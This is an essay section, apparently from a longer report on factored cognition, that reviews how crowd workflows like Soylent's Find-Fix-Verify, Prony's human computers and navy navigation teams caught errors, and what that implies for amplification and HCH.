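CastingWords, a transcription company, cut each recording into short overlapping segments and paid people online to type them out. Other workers checked the typing, and a program joined the segments into a full transcript, so nobody had to listen to the whole recording.

In a crowd workflow, a requester's program hands small paid tasks to strangers and combines the results. Much of the research used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where the most common payment for a task in February 2010 was three cents. Workers pick their own tasks, often finish one in less than a minute, and may never come back. They are close to a decomposed team, and are much easier to recruit than the AI researchers who took part in Ought's sessions. Some studies also paid other people to do the whole task alone, for comparison.

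### Find-Fix-Verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) added a crowd to Microsoft Word. A writer selects a passage, and the software pays Mechanical Turk workers to shorten or proofread it. The project involved 8,809 workers. Its rule of thumb was that about 30% of results are poor when workers can edit freely.

Some workers did as little as they could. Given an essay paragraph full of mistakes about *Of Mice and Men*, one worker inserted a single character. Others did too much, like the worker who was asked to reword a phrase and replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row. Workers also introduced new errors, such as cutting the novel's title to *Of Mice* or calling it a movie. Such errors build up if one person's output becomes the next person's input.

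The remedy was to divide the editing into three stages, called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, the program runs them as follows:

1. **Find.** Ten workers read the paragraph and mark places that could be shorter. The program keeps any place that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Five workers see one of these places highlighted in the paragraph and rewrite only that part. They also say whether it could go altogether.
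3. **Verify.** Five new workers compare the rewrites and mark those that contain bad grammar or style, or that change the meaning. The program drops any rewrite that a majority marks. Nobody who worked on the Fix stage may vote.

If people are slow to accept the tasks, the program continues with as few as six workers in the first stage and three in each of the others.

Finding a problem requires much less agreement than a majority vote. If only 30% of readers would notice a mistake, at least two out of ten will mark it 85% of the time, but a majority will mark it only about 5% of the time. The low threshold also lets through some passages that need no change, but workers in the later stages can leave those alone.

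The Find stage is separate because a worker who both finds and fixes problems can choose the easiest one and stop. When different people do the fixing, the program can send them to passages they would have skipped. The program can also group alternative rewrites of the same passage, which would be hard to do with five freely edited paragraphs.

### How much the checking repaired

Bernstein and colleagues tested the shortening on five texts, from a blog post to dense technical writing, and reduced them to between 78% and 90% of their original length. The three stages typically took just under two minutes of work, after about 18 minutes of waiting for workers. The cost was $1.41 per paragraph.

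They then checked the grammar of all 126 rewrites that workers had suggested, and compared it with the votes:

| | Kept after the vote | Removed by the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 74 | 15 |
| Ungrammatical | 18 | 19 |

The vote reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites from 29% to 20%, a modest gain for an extra stage of work. The voters also rejected 15 grammatical rewrites. They may have been right to reject some of those, since a rewrite can be grammatical and still change the meaning. But on grammar alone, they misjudged 33 of the 126 rewrites, or 26%.

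Voting worked better in proofreading. Workers suggested 62 different corrections, 28 of them ungrammatical, but the winning corrections fixed 29 of the 33 errors the crowd had found. Bernstein and colleagues take this as a sign that workers are much better at checking than at writing. Their shortening figures support this less well, perhaps because the two votes had different aims. Proofreaders voted for the best suggestion, so one good suggestion was enough, provided it won. If three people each independently write a bad correction 30% of the time, at least one correction will be good 97% of the time. In shortening, the program was designed to keep as many rewrites as possible, so voters had to catch every bad one separately.

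The crowd found 33 of the 49 errors in the five texts it proofread and fixed 29 of them. At least one error remained in every text, so the crowd failed all five times by the strictest standard, which requires a text with no errors. It was still useful to the writer, because Word's checker found only 15 of the errors, and the two together found 82%. The crowd also noticed a mistake in Bernstein and colleagues' own paper that Word, eight authors and six reviewers had missed.

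Many of the remaining errors occurred because the workers lacked knowledge, and more voters would not have supplied it. The crowd found only 5 of the 12 errors in a text by someone still learning English. The workers did not know that "GUI" stands for "graphical user interface", so they could not tell that the writer meant the plural.

Other errors arose when separate edits did not fit together. One technical sentence named two parts of a digital key and explained each in brackets. Two workers each shortened a different part of the sentence, but one cut the words in brackets and the other cut the main phrase, so the results did not match. Both could see the whole paragraph, but neither could see the other's edit. A reader of the finished paragraph could have noticed the mismatch, but Find-Fix-Verify leaves that reading to the person who requested the work.

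Soylent also let users write their own instructions for the crowd. In one test, workers had to change a paragraph from the past tense to the present. All understood the request, but only 20% to 60% returned a flawless paragraph, depending on who had written the instructions. Some changed every verb except one. A user who skims the result could easily miss the mistake, and so could the next worker in a longer workflow.

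Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the crowd with one person editing the same texts alone for the same money, so their results show how well this division of work did, but not whether it was better than paying one careful editor.

### Articles by crowds and by individuals

To test whether a crowd could structure a new text as well as edit an existing one, researchers had Mechanical Turk workers write encyclopedia articles about New York City. One worker made an outline with headings such as "Getting there" and "Neighborhoods". For each heading, several others submitted one fact each, with a link to its source. Another worker turned those facts into a paragraph, and a program placed the paragraphs one after another. Eight other people each wrote a whole article alone and were paid about as much as an entire crowd. Fifteen workers then rated each article from 1 to 5 on its use of facts,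 its spelling and grammar, its structure, and how much they liked it.

| | Written by crowds | Written by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 5 | 8 |
| Average payment per article | $3.26 | $3.05 |
| Average length in words | 658 | 393 |
| Average rating | 4.01 | 3.75 |

The crowds' articles scored slightly higher and varied less in quality. The article on New York in the Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in plain language, scored 3.95. Each crowd article took 36 small tasks on average, and its writers produced a coherent article without talking to each other.

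This experiment is better evidence for divided work than Ought's relays, because it included people who worked alone. But it was small and covered only one topic, and the difference in ratings was only just statistically significant. The individuals wrote much shorter articles, perhaps because three dollars was poor pay for researching and writing a whole one. Crowds may therefore have scored higher because they did more work for the same money. The raters also judged how the articles used facts, which is different from checking whether the facts were true.

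The topic also suited the method. A paragraph on getting around the city does not depend on the paragraph about its history, so the program could simply join them. If two workers had mentioned the subway, the article would have been repetitive but no less accurate.

The outline was the most fragile part, because every later task depended on it and only one person wrote it. In one of the five articles, a bad outline spoiled the work that followed.

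To reduce this risk, the researchers tested whether workers could combine several outlines into a better one. Twenty workers each outlined an article on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty others each built a new outline from parts of three of these, without adding anything. When further workers compared an original outline with a merged one, they preferred the merged one 61% of the time. Seven original outlines won 35% or fewer of their comparisons, but no merged outline did that badly.

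The researchers concluded that merging can work better than voting, but they did not compare merged outlines with outlines chosen by vote. Someone who picked the best of three outlines would also have beaten the average original. The highest-scoring outlines are better evidence for merging. The best original won 74% of its comparisons, while three merged outlines did better than that and one won 90%. The workers who wrote those three probably improved on their material, which was possible because an outline is short enough for one person to read three of them.

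Dividing the work can also make people willing to do it. In another test, workers compared cars for a suburban family. One listed what the family should look for, another listed possible cars, and others filled in the cells of the resulting table. The crowd finished the table in 54 small tasks for $3.70. The researchers could not get any one person to produce a similar table alone, even for more money. The obstacle was motivation, since one person could certainly compare a few cars in an afternoon.

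### The designer who sees the whole

In the New York articles, workers chose the headings, but the researchers had already decided that an article needs an outline, then facts, then paragraphs. The researchers knew what an encyclopedia article looks like, so they could foresee which pieces would fit together. Their contribution is easier to see in a harder task.

The same researchers asked a crowd to turn a scientific paper into a newspaper story. The paper, published in *Science*, described how people's knowledge of each other's choices affects which songs become popular. Two professional journalists helped the researchers work out what such a story must contain, including an opening, an account of the experiment and a quote from an expert. The researchers then designed a separate small workflow for each part. The finished process had 31 kinds of task, used 262 contributions from workers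 and cost about $100.

For the opening, the researchers first gave workers the whole paper and asked for its most important finding, but this was too much for them. After several attempts, the researchers gave them only the paper's abstract, along with the abstract of a different paper and the opening a journalist might write for that other paper. Workers then did quite well. After ten openings had come in, one of the journalists noted that seven contained the main point.

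The workers did not need to read the paper because the people who wrote it had already reduced it to a paragraph. Those people understood the whole, and they had done the hardest part of dividing the work before any worker started. Others who understood the whole had tried several ways of setting the task and kept the one that worked.

Four people with relevant knowledge, including one of the paper's authors and a journalist, rated the results on a seven-point scale. The openings scored between 1.25 and 6.25. The descriptions of the experiment, which required workers to read a longer part of the paper, scored between 1.8 and 4.4. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned the important finding that it was highly unpredictable which songs would become popular. The paper's author said many professional reporters had missed it too, so dividing the work may not have caused the omission. But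 a team that had only the crowd's output could not have known anything was missing.

*Dropping the Baton* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019) points out that many tests of crowd systems give workers ideal input and very detailed instructions. One example is Cascade, in which workers sort a large collection of items into categories without anyone needing to see the whole collection. Its categories reached 80% to 90% of the quality of those made by experts, but researchers had first cut the original texts into smaller items by hand.

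Crowds do worse when they have to manage the division of work themselves. According to Li and colleagues, earlier studies found that neither crowds nor inexperienced organisers could adapt a given workflow well enough to succeed. Workers can fill in somebody else's plan, and they can write an outline when they already know what kind of thing it should be. There is much less evidence that people who see only fragments can invent the plan, which factored cognition requires at every level of the tree.

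### A clue in one document and its meaning in another

In the New York articles, a worker could recognise a good fact without knowing what the others had found. Li and colleagues chose a task in which workers often cannot do this. They gave crowd workers a fictional terrorist plot, adapted from a training exercise for intelligence analysts, and asked where the terrorists planned to set off a bomb. A crowd in an earlier study had failed to solve this mystery, though crowds had solved easier ones with a similar method.

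The evidence consisted of 15 reports, most of them about 400 words long. Ten mixed useful information with irrelevant details, and the other five were decoys that described similar plots. Three of the terrorists used false names. Some reports recorded phone calls between anonymous numbers, and others named the numbers' owners. A worker needed both kinds of report to know who had made a call or to have any reason to think that an owner's number mattered.

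The 325 workers took part in a five-step workflow that began with a search for relevant reports. Everyone knew the question, the time of the attack and the terrorists' names, so they had more context than the readers in the novel example. No expert corrected the work between steps.

Li and colleagues ran steps in two ways to separate workers' own mistakes from those they inherited. Workers started either from what earlier workers had produced or from a correct version based on the exercise's answer sheet. If workers do badly even with correct input, the step itself is too hard for them, but if they do badly only with the crowd's input, the problem comes from an earlier step.

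Workers made mistakes at every step, and these carried over into later steps. Li and colleagues were surprised that later workers partly made up for them, both when someone had let irrelevant material through and when someone had left out something important. A later worker can simply discard an irrelevant report, but making up for an omission is harder and probably requires other evidence that points the same way. Where later workers can make up for mistakes, some steps can fail without ruining the result.

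This is encouraging, but partial repair is a much weaker result than solving the mystery. Still, the crowd's failure to solve it is weak evidence against dividing the work, because earlier research had indicated that even a single committed analyst who saw everything would find it difficult.

The experiment also varied how much material each worker received. The best amount depended on the kind of data and on the step. More context lets a worker see a phone call and the owner's name together, but it also gives them more to read and more irrelevant details that could mislead them. A designer therefore has to find the right amount for each step by trying several. This is possible in a training exercise with an answer sheet, but much harder when nobody knows the answer.

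Li and colleagues also reviewed earlier crowd studies of this kind, which often reported accuracy around 60% and sometimes above 90%. Many studies did not report accuracy. They instead counted the responses or asked people for their opinion of the results, neither of which measures reliability.

### Only the program has the big picture

*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) is the most direct attempt to remove the person who sees the whole. It argues that earlier efforts, from Wikipedia to small teams of online experts, depend on a few people who keep the big picture in mind, and that these people limit how much the rest can do. In its own system, a computer program coordinates workers who each see only a part. They collect information from different sources and combine it into an answer, and an overall view is supposed to emerge from their small contributions.

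One question in the study was how to unclog a bathroom drain (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). Bosch, the engineering company, planned to extend the system to diagnosis and repair. These are sensible uses, because practical advice can be useful even if parts of it contain mistakes. An article that describes five ways to clear a drain is still useful if the crowd missed a sixth or explained one twice. The terrorist plot, however, has one right answer, and the crowd can miss it by overlooking a single phone number.

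People have also asked how to unclog a drain many times, and much of the relevant material already consists of complete answers, so the crowd only has to select and combine them. A good article made this way is evidence that people can combine knowledge without anyone reading all of it, which is a substantial part of what a team must do when no member sees the whole task. It is much weaker evidence that such a team can work out an answer nobody has written down.

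The program's overall plan also came from its designers, who had to know in advance that the system should gather information and organise it into an answer. They did not need to know anything about drains, so the same plan could serve for many topics. This is an advance on the newspaper story, where the researchers and journalists designed the tasks around one kind of article and tested them on one paper. But a plan for practical questions would not necessarily suit investigating a terrorist plot or designing a transit system.

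### When the plan has to change

When the researchers found that their task for the newspaper story was too large, they changed it and tried again. Their workers could not have changed it, because a worker who received a badly designed piece could only do it badly or leave it for somebody else.

Bernstein (2017), who had led the work on Soylent, treated this difficulty as a general objection. He argued that organisations have to keep changing their structure during a project, but the programs that run crowds had not allowed for open-ended changes. A second problem is that members of a crowd have just met and may soon leave, whereas colleagues in an ordinary firm gradually learn how to work with each other.

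Bernstein's answer was to organise a crowd like a film crew or a disaster response team. A camera operator who has never met the director still knows what to expect from a director, so people can work together from the start if each has a familiar role. In his scheme, software defines the expertise each role needs, groups workers into teams with a shared goal, and places the roles in a hierarchy that determines who may decide what. The organisation can change its structure as it learns more about the work.

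This probably makes crowds better at complicated projects, but it does so by giving up much of what makes a team decomposed. Members of a film crew know they are making a film, and somebody with authority keeps track of the whole. Such a team's success, like an ordinary firm's, would be little evidence about workers who see only their own piece.

The objection also applies less directly to amplification than to a fixed workflow. In amplification, the person *H* sees each answer before asking the next question, so *H* can change the plan, but only in response to what the answers contain. If a helper sees that a question is badly posed but only gives the best answer they can, *H* will carry on with the wrong plan. A simple improvement would be to let every helper return a complaint as well as an answer. Helpers would need some practice to know when a complaint was worth making.

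### From crowds to amplification

A crowd's failure is weak evidence that a task cannot be divided, because crowd workers differ from the helpers in amplification in ways that should make crowds do worse. They are strangers with little training, and many are paid by the piece, so each extra minute of care lowers their hourly wage. A person who has practised dividing problems for weeks might leave out fewer important details and write clearer instructions. Some of the poor work in Soylent came from a lack of effort, which might not be a problem with copies of a model that had learned to do the task properly.

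Crowds also had other advantages that an amplified team would lack. The designers of these workflows had usually seen the whole task and knew what a good result looked like, so they could run a workflow, look at the result and change the tasks. Bernstein and colleagues carried out dozens of experiments on Mechanical Turk in the year before they published. In amplification, *H* has to divide each new question without such trial runs, and the questions of greatest interest are ones that *H* cannot answer alone. If *H* cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, *H* also cannot tell which of two ways of dividing the question worked better.

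The workflows were also shallow. An article about New York went from an outline to facts to paragraphs, and even the workflow for the terrorist plot had only five steps. Every worker on the article could understand what the final product was. In a deep tree, a helper ten levels down might have no idea what the original question was about, and none of these experiments tested whether people can do good work in that position.

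Workers were also not always as isolated as the workflows assumed. Field research on paid crowd platforms found that workers collaborate even where the platform is not built for it, partly because they value the contact. Two friends who discuss a task can clear up confusing instructions, but they can also make the same mistake. If they both vote on the same piece, the program will count their votes as two independent opinions.

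### Workers who can ask a language model

All of these experiments took place before people could easily hand such tasks to a chatbot, so their results, though flawed, measured what people did with small pieces. Anyone repeating them now has to consider that a worker can paste the piece into a language model and submit its answer. This takes a few seconds and pays the same as doing the work, so the workers who once inserted a single character have an obvious reason to do it.

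Crowd workers can now use language models, so researchers running an experiment no longer know whether they are testing the workers or a model. Better results than in 2010 might mean that the task was divided better, or only that a capable model helped the workers. Comparing them with people who work alone would not settle this, because those people can use a model too. The comparison might even favour individuals more than it used to, since a model can write a whole article about New York as easily as it can supply one fact.

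Redundancy also becomes less useful, because five voters who separately ask the same model are in effect one voter, and even different models often choose the same wrong answer. A researcher could mistake five matching votes for strong agreement among people. Soylent's rule that nobody may vote on their own rewrite would not prevent this, because one worker could submit a model's rewrite and another could use the same model to approve it.

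Models can also bring back the context that the experiment was meant to remove. Suppose a worker must summarise ten pages of *Pride and Prejudice* without seeing the rest. A model helping the worker has probably learned the plot from its training data, so its summary may mention that a character will later turn out to be a liar, even though those pages don't reveal it. The team would then do well because the model supplied information from the rest of the book.

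Researchers can reduce these problems by using unpublished material and having people work under supervision on computers without access to a model. They used to catch inattentive workers with simple questions about the text, such as how many sections an article has, but a model can answer those too. Supervision costs far more than three cents a task, and a supervised room holds far fewer people than the thousands who took part in Soylent. New experiments on decomposed teams will therefore probably be small, or it will be unclear who did the work.

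## How did human computers and ships' crews catch each other's errors?

In the 1790s a computer was a person who did sums for a living. The French government employed about twenty of them in Paris to make the largest mathematical tables yet attempted. Most only added and subtracted, and did not need to know what the numbers meant. They worked much like a team in which no member sees the whole task. Their finished sheets still exist, so historians can search them for mistakes.

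The tables consisted mainly of logarithms. Before electronic calculators, people multiplied large numbers by looking up their logarithms and adding them, so one wrong entry could spoil any calculation that used it. France needed new tables because its metric reform divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90. Gaspard de Prony, who ran the land survey office, took charge in 1793, and his staff finished around the middle of 1796. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, reconstructs how the staff worked from payrolls, letters and the two surviving manuscript copies.

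### Logarithms by addition

Five or six leading mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and decided how many digits to keep. Planners who knew calculus used the formulas to work out starting numbers for each stretch of the table. They wrote these numbers on sheets for the computers and checked the sheets when they were returned.

Prony said he took the idea from the pin factory in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, although Smith's workers each had a different job and nearly all of Prony's computers did the same one. He later claimed to have had 150 to 200 computers, but the payrolls suggest there were never more than 20 or 25.

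The computers used the method of differences, which is easiest to see with square numbers. The squares of 31, 32 and 33 are 961, 1,024 and 1,089. The gaps between them are 63 and 65, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. Someone who receives only the numbers 961, 63 and 2 can continue the table by addition, without ever squaring anything. If *f*(*n*) is the entry for *n*, Δ*f*(*n*) is the gap to the next entry, and Δ²*f*(*n*) is the amount by which that gap grows, then

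*f*(*n* + 1) = *f*(*n*) + Δ*f*(*n*) and Δ*f*(*n* + 1) = Δ*f*(*n*) + Δ²*f*(*n*).

Logarithms need more levels of differences, often six, and even then the rule holds only approximately. The planners therefore usually supplied a new starting line every 200 numbers.

A good computer could fill in 200 logarithms a day, which took roughly 900 to 1,000 additions and subtractions. If one in a thousand went wrong, only about 37% of days would pass without an error. But each stretch of logarithms ended at a number whose logarithm the planners had already worked out directly, so they could compare the computer's last figure with their own. Rounding kept the two from matching exactly, so Prony had the logarithms worked out to 14 decimals to get 12 correct ones.

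The office also did all the calculations twice. Separate sections of planners and computers produced two complete copies, which other staff could compare. Roegel infers that when the copies differed, somebody redid one of the calculations until the two matched.

Edward Sang, who made his own tables in the nineteenth century, complained that computers learned whether a long stretch of work was right only when they reached the end. He believed the computers had come to exchange and correct each other's sheets, which would have made the second copy nearly useless as a check. Sang had never seen their tables, and Roegel thinks he exaggerated. However, in at least one place somebody evidently decided to hide an error.

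On some sheets, making the work more accurate can also make it harder to check. A computer who works forwards from one starting line and backwards from the next is never more than 100 steps from a planner's figure, so rounding errors build up less. But the two runs meet in the middle, where the computer has no planner's figure to compare them with.

Even addition left room for judgment because nobody had fully specified when to round. Some computers rounded at every step, and others carried an extra digit. Roegel thinks Prony probably realised too late how much he had left unspecified.

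### Two copies with the same mistake

The two copies are nearly identical apart from one section, even in their mistakes. When Roegel found a wrong value in one copy, it was almost certainly in the other as well. These shared mistakes don't show how often two people made the same slip independently, because the staff redid calculations until the copies matched. However, the science writer Dionysius Lardner reported in 1834 that Prony had many times seen three or more computers work separately and return the same wrong number.

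The exception is the section with the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 10,000, where the office seems never to have compared the two copies properly. The planners most likely calculated this section themselves, to 19 decimals. Of 120 entries that Roegel examined between 1163 and 1401, the copies disagree on 114. Between 9896 and 10,000 they disagree on only 21 of 105, but each copy has 102 wrong entries. At least 81 entries must therefore have the same wrong digits in both copies, and a comparison would have missed those errors.

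In this range, nearly all the figures are slightly too low. Roegel suspects that the planners wrongly omitted a small term from the formula. If so, the errors are correlated because even careful people who use the same incomplete formula will get the same wrong answer.

Most of the errors affect only the last few of the 19 decimals, so they may not count as errors by the standard of 12 correct decimals. The error in the logarithm of 1082 is more serious. Both copies have an 8 instead of a 7 in the tenth decimal place, and Prony cited this entry as proof that an older table by the English mathematician Henry Briggs was wrong. Other volumes of Prony's tables have the right digit, so someone comparing the volumes could have found the mistake. Legendre later published some of the logarithms from this section and copied many of its errors.

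The section that the planners computed themselves is only weak support for Prony's remark that the people who knew the most were not the best computers. The planners worked without the checks that they applied to everyone else's work, and they may have done this section last, as the project ran out of time. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of checking than against the value of knowing mathematics.

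Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating machines, took Prony's office as a model. He is credited with the rule that a second person who repeats a task by the same method will also repeat the first person's mistakes. A second person using a different method would therefore provide a better check. *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables* describes a table to 28 decimals whose maker worked out each logarithm by two independent processes, connecting each prime number with two distinct sets of other primes.

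For example, there are different ways to calculate the logarithm of 7. One starts from 7 × 7, which is 49 and next to 50, or 2 × 5 × 5. A short formula gives the small difference between the logarithms of 49 and 50, so anyone who knows the logarithms of 2 and 5 can find that of 7. Another starts from 7 × 11 × 13, which is 1,001 and next to 1,000. Slips in the two calculations are very unlikely to produce the same wrong digits.

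### A check that needs no second copy

The Mathematical Tables Project began in New York in 1938 as part of a US government jobs programme for the unemployed. It employed 450 human computers. Arnold Lowan directed it, and the mathematician Gertrude Blanch led the technical work. Many of the workers had little schooling, so the planners broke each calculation into simple arithmetic and set it out on worksheets that workers could follow without understanding the function being tabulated.

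The staff recalculated results and also checked them by differencing, which turns Prony's method of making tables into a way of testing them. Suppose a worker copies a short table of squares and swaps two digits, so that the square of 34 becomes 1,165 instead of 1,156. A checker subtracts each entry from the next, and then does the same with the results:

| Number | Entry | Change from the entry above | Change in that change |
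|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 961 | | |
| 32 | 1,024 | 63 | |
| 33 | 1,089 | 65 | 2 |
| 34 | 1,165 | 76 | 11 |
| 35 | 1,225 | 60 | −16 |
| 36 | 1,296 | 71 | 11 |
| 37 | 1,369 | 73 | 2 |

The last column should contain only 2s, but three of its values are off, by 9, −18 and 9. A single entry that is too large by *e* always produces the pattern *e*, −2*e*, *e*, so one entry must be 9 too large. The −16 comes from the entries for 33, 34 and 35, and the middle one is wrong: it should be 1,156, not 1,165. The checker can find and correct the error without knowing that the entries are squares.

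Further rounds of subtraction make an error even easier to see. By the sixth round, its largest effect is 20 times its original size, while the differences between correct values of a smooth function have usually shrunk almost to zero. A table-maker can therefore find an error far too small to notice in the entries themselves.

Differencing does not catch a mistake that leaves the table smooth. If a planner preparing a table of squares gives a computer 64 as the first gap instead of 63, the computer can add correctly and still get 961, 1,025, 1,091, 1,159, 1,229, 1,301 and 1,375. The last column of differences is all 2s, yet every entry after the first is wrong. To discover this, somebody has to work out one of the later squares separately, such as 37 squared, which is 1,369.

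The project's tables had a good reputation for accuracy, but this is weak evidence of their error rate because a reputation depends on the mistakes that users notice and report.

A tidy table is unusually easy to check because its neighbouring entries almost determine each other. In the example of the novel, a checker could notice a contradiction between notes, but could not use the notes on pages 31 to 40 and 51 to 60 to work out a plot point missing from the note on pages 41 to 50.

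### Three lines on a chart

A ship entering a harbour needs to know its position within minutes, so its crew cannot spend days on a second copy. In *Navigating US Navy Ships*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins recalls going to sea on several ships to study navigation on the bridge. He was a navigator himself, and wrote about the work in his 1995 book, *Cognition in the Wild*.

On the open sea one person usually navigates, but near land a team takes over. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, which summarises his account, the team has up to ten people in four connected parts of the bridge. Observers on the two sides of the ship view landmarks through a telescopic sight and read off each one's bearing, a three-digit number that gives its direction. They report the bearings to a plotter, who uses them to draw a line through each landmark on the chart. The ship is somewhere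 on each line, so its position is where the lines cross.

Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter always uses three. Because small inaccuracies are normal, the lines form a small triangle, and a mistake in one line makes the triangle larger. If a landmark is three nautical miles away, an error of one degree shifts its line by nearly 100 metres. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that the plotter catches many mistakes this way without doing a separate check.

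As with differencing, the crew checks different results against each other, so nobody has to repeat a measurement. The check also has a similar weakness. If the compass reads two degrees too high in every direction, the triangle will often grow, but the three lines can still meet at a single point in the wrong place if the ship and the landmarks lie on one circle.

### People who have done each other's jobs

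Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high error rates on the ships, but the teams corrected nearly all the errors before they affected the final result. The third line accounts for only part of this success. Much of the rest came from people noticing mistakes in other people's work.

To catch a mistake, a person has to see or hear it, know what the right result would look like, and be paying attention. The navy's career path helped sailors gain that knowledge. New sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting, which is the same order in which information passes through the team. A plotter who receives a bad bearing has usually taken bearings and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins saw no sign that anyone had planned this.

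At noon, with the ship already west of the harbour, one novice had to work out how far west it could sail and still return to harbour by four. He measured how far the ship could sail in an hour and marked off four such lengths from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster who was watching pointed out that the ship could not sail all the way to that mark, because it also had to come back.

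The right method is to set aside the time needed to return from the present position, then sail west for half of what is left. If the ship was an hour from harbour, for example, three hours were left, so it could sail west for another hour and a half and take two and a half hours to return. The novice's measurements may have been correct. Someone checking his arithmetic could have found no error, and other novices might well have made the same mistake. The quartermaster saw the problem because he knew what the captain wanted the answer for.

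AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of Hutchins's 1990 chapter, reports that the real division of labour differed greatly from the official one because people often helped with each other's tasks. They could do this because they could see each other's work and knew how to do it.

Bearing observers often treated their job as reading a meter and did not think of the number as a direction. They knew what the numbers were for, but they let through mistakes they could have recognised. Seifert and Hutchins suggest a compass display that shows the full circle, to remind observers where they are looking. But they warn that an observer who knows roughly what the answer should be may read the expected number instead of the true one, which makes the bearing less useful as an independent check.

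Teams whose members each see only part of the task face the same trade-off. More context would help a reader spot an implausible note about the heroine's marriage, but it would also make the reader more likely to find what the coordinator expects.

Overlapping knowledge has other drawbacks. The navy has to train several people in each skill, and people who can overhear everything get distracted. When the workload is heavy, tired people make more mistakes and their colleagues have less time to notice them. Some ships had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the team without doing any of the calculations. This guaranteed that somebody was paying attention to the whole task, but it occupied a skilled worker, who often noticed a mistake later than someone doing the calculation would have.

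### When an instrument fails

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a large ship that had an engineering breakdown on its way into harbour. The team lost an important navigational instrument and could no longer use its normal procedure. The members tried various calculations and ways of sharing them, rather chaotically, until they reached a new, stable arrangement.

In hindsight, the new division of the mental work looked like something a good designer might have planned. The members had consciously thought out some of it, but Hutchins argues that it arose as each person adjusted to what seemed necessary in their own part of the job, and that together they reached the solution before any of them understood it.

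A plotter waiting for a long sum might ask a colleague for one part of it early. If that helps, the colleague might supply the same part early next time, and after a few rounds they would have divided the sum in a new way without discussing it.

This case is encouraging for factored cognition in one respect, because it suggests that people can find a good way to divide a task without anyone planning the whole. The experiments on paid crowds offered little evidence of that. But the sailors, unlike workers who each complete one small piece and leave, could see who was overloaded, hear which numbers were missing and try again a few minutes later with the same colleagues.

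Prony's computers never had to reorganise, because the method for one stretch of logarithms also worked for the next. His planners could divide the work once and build in checks, and the computers could then work accurately in near-isolation. But if a starting line had been wrong, the computers would have had no reason to suspect it. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had the same difficulty with a file in the wrong units.

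A decomposed team that works on an open-ended question may have neither advantage, because nobody knows in advance the right way to divide the work and the members cannot watch each other. A designer could restore some of the ship's crew's advantage, for example by having people spend time in several roles before they settle into one. They would then know what usually goes wrong in the pieces they receive, even if they knew nothing about the question.

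### How often did errors get through?

These cases show how people caught errors, but they provide no failure rate. Prony's bound volumes contain clean copies, so they do not show how many mistakes the computers made in their drafts. Glued paper strips mark some later corrections, but nobody can count the errors that a computer noticed and fixed before copying out a sheet.

In the ship studies, Seifert and Hutchins give no counts, and "virtually all" could describe very different levels of safety. If a team makes 1,000 errors in a year, catching 99% of them leaves ten and catching 99.9% leaves one. Every team they observed worked satisfactorily, so they had no failing teams to compare with the successful ones. Even with recordings, the researchers may have missed mistakes that everyone on the bridge missed.

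Researchers could estimate the number of unseen errors by having two people check the same work separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second person found 24 of the first person's 40, or 60%. If the second person's 30 errors are also 60% of the total, there are about 50 errors (30 / 0.6). Together they found 46, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both people tend to overlook the same kinds of error, as two checkers with the same training probably would.

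## Does a team become reliable if all its members want the same thing?

Someone in Prony's office hid an error instead of reporting it. A sailor who misreads a bearing has much less reason to hide the mistake, because everyone on the bridge wants the ship to avoid the rocks.

Supporters of HCH expect its members to behave more like the sailor. In an ordinary bureaucracy, people compete for budgets and promotions, protect their own departments and keep bad news from their managers. In HCH, every member is a copy of the person who asked the question, so they all want the same outcome and none gains by distorting the work. If self-interest causes most of the trouble in bureaucracies, HCH should avoid most of it.

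The sceptic who recounted a participant's complaints about Ought's relays doubts that self-interest is the main reason bureaucracies work badly. He thinks most people in them are decent and trying to help. Government intelligence agencies have much the same purpose as HCH, which is to help the people at the top make decisions. In his experience, organisations of this kind work no better than others.

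### What economists assume about interests

Suppose a carpenter can make a table for $60 and a customer would pay up to $80 for it, but neither knows the other's figure. Any price in between would leave both better off. But if the carpenter asks for $90 and the customer offers $50, each hoping for a better deal, they may never agree, and they would lose the $20 of total benefit from the sale. If both cared only about the total benefit, they would tell each other their true figures.

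A critic of the sceptic based an argument on economic models of this kind. Economists use them to explain why firms exist and why markets waste resources, and these explanations depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most of the waste in the models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why people join large hierarchical firms instead of working as independent contractors, or why monopolies do harm. A monopolist sets a price so high that some customers go without, even though they would have paid more than the product cost to make, but one who cared about customers as much as profits would serve them too.

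If this is right, the failures of real organisations are poor evidence about HCH, because people in real organisations have different interests. He still had doubts, for other reasons, about whether HCH would work, and allowed that the economists might be wrong.

The sceptic had studied the same economics, but he thinks a major limit on organisations is the difficulty of credit assignment, which means working out which contributions made a result better or worse. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, since a firm needs to know whom to reward. But a team also needs this information to improve its work, even if nobody wants a reward. If the coordinator in the novel example learns that the answer about the heroine was wrong, any of 66 other people may have caused the mistake. Even if they would all readily admit a mistake, the reader who left out the remark on page 30 does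 not know that it mattered.

His evidence is his memory of working at start-ups of about 20 people. The staff mostly seemed to want the same thing and did not try to take credit for each other's work, yet the firms had plenty of coordination problems. This is weak evidence about teams with fully shared values, because the staff still had their own careers and reputations to think about.

The sceptic concedes that people distort credit a little by reflex, but notes that copies of a person would have the same reflexes. Someone who dislikes being wrong may leave out evidence against their own answer, avoid a test that would probably refute it, or blame a failure on somebody else's sub-question. This is a good objection to the claim that HCH has shared values, because the copies may agree completely about what is best for the world and each still prefer that someone else had made the mistake.

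### Prices among people who trust each other

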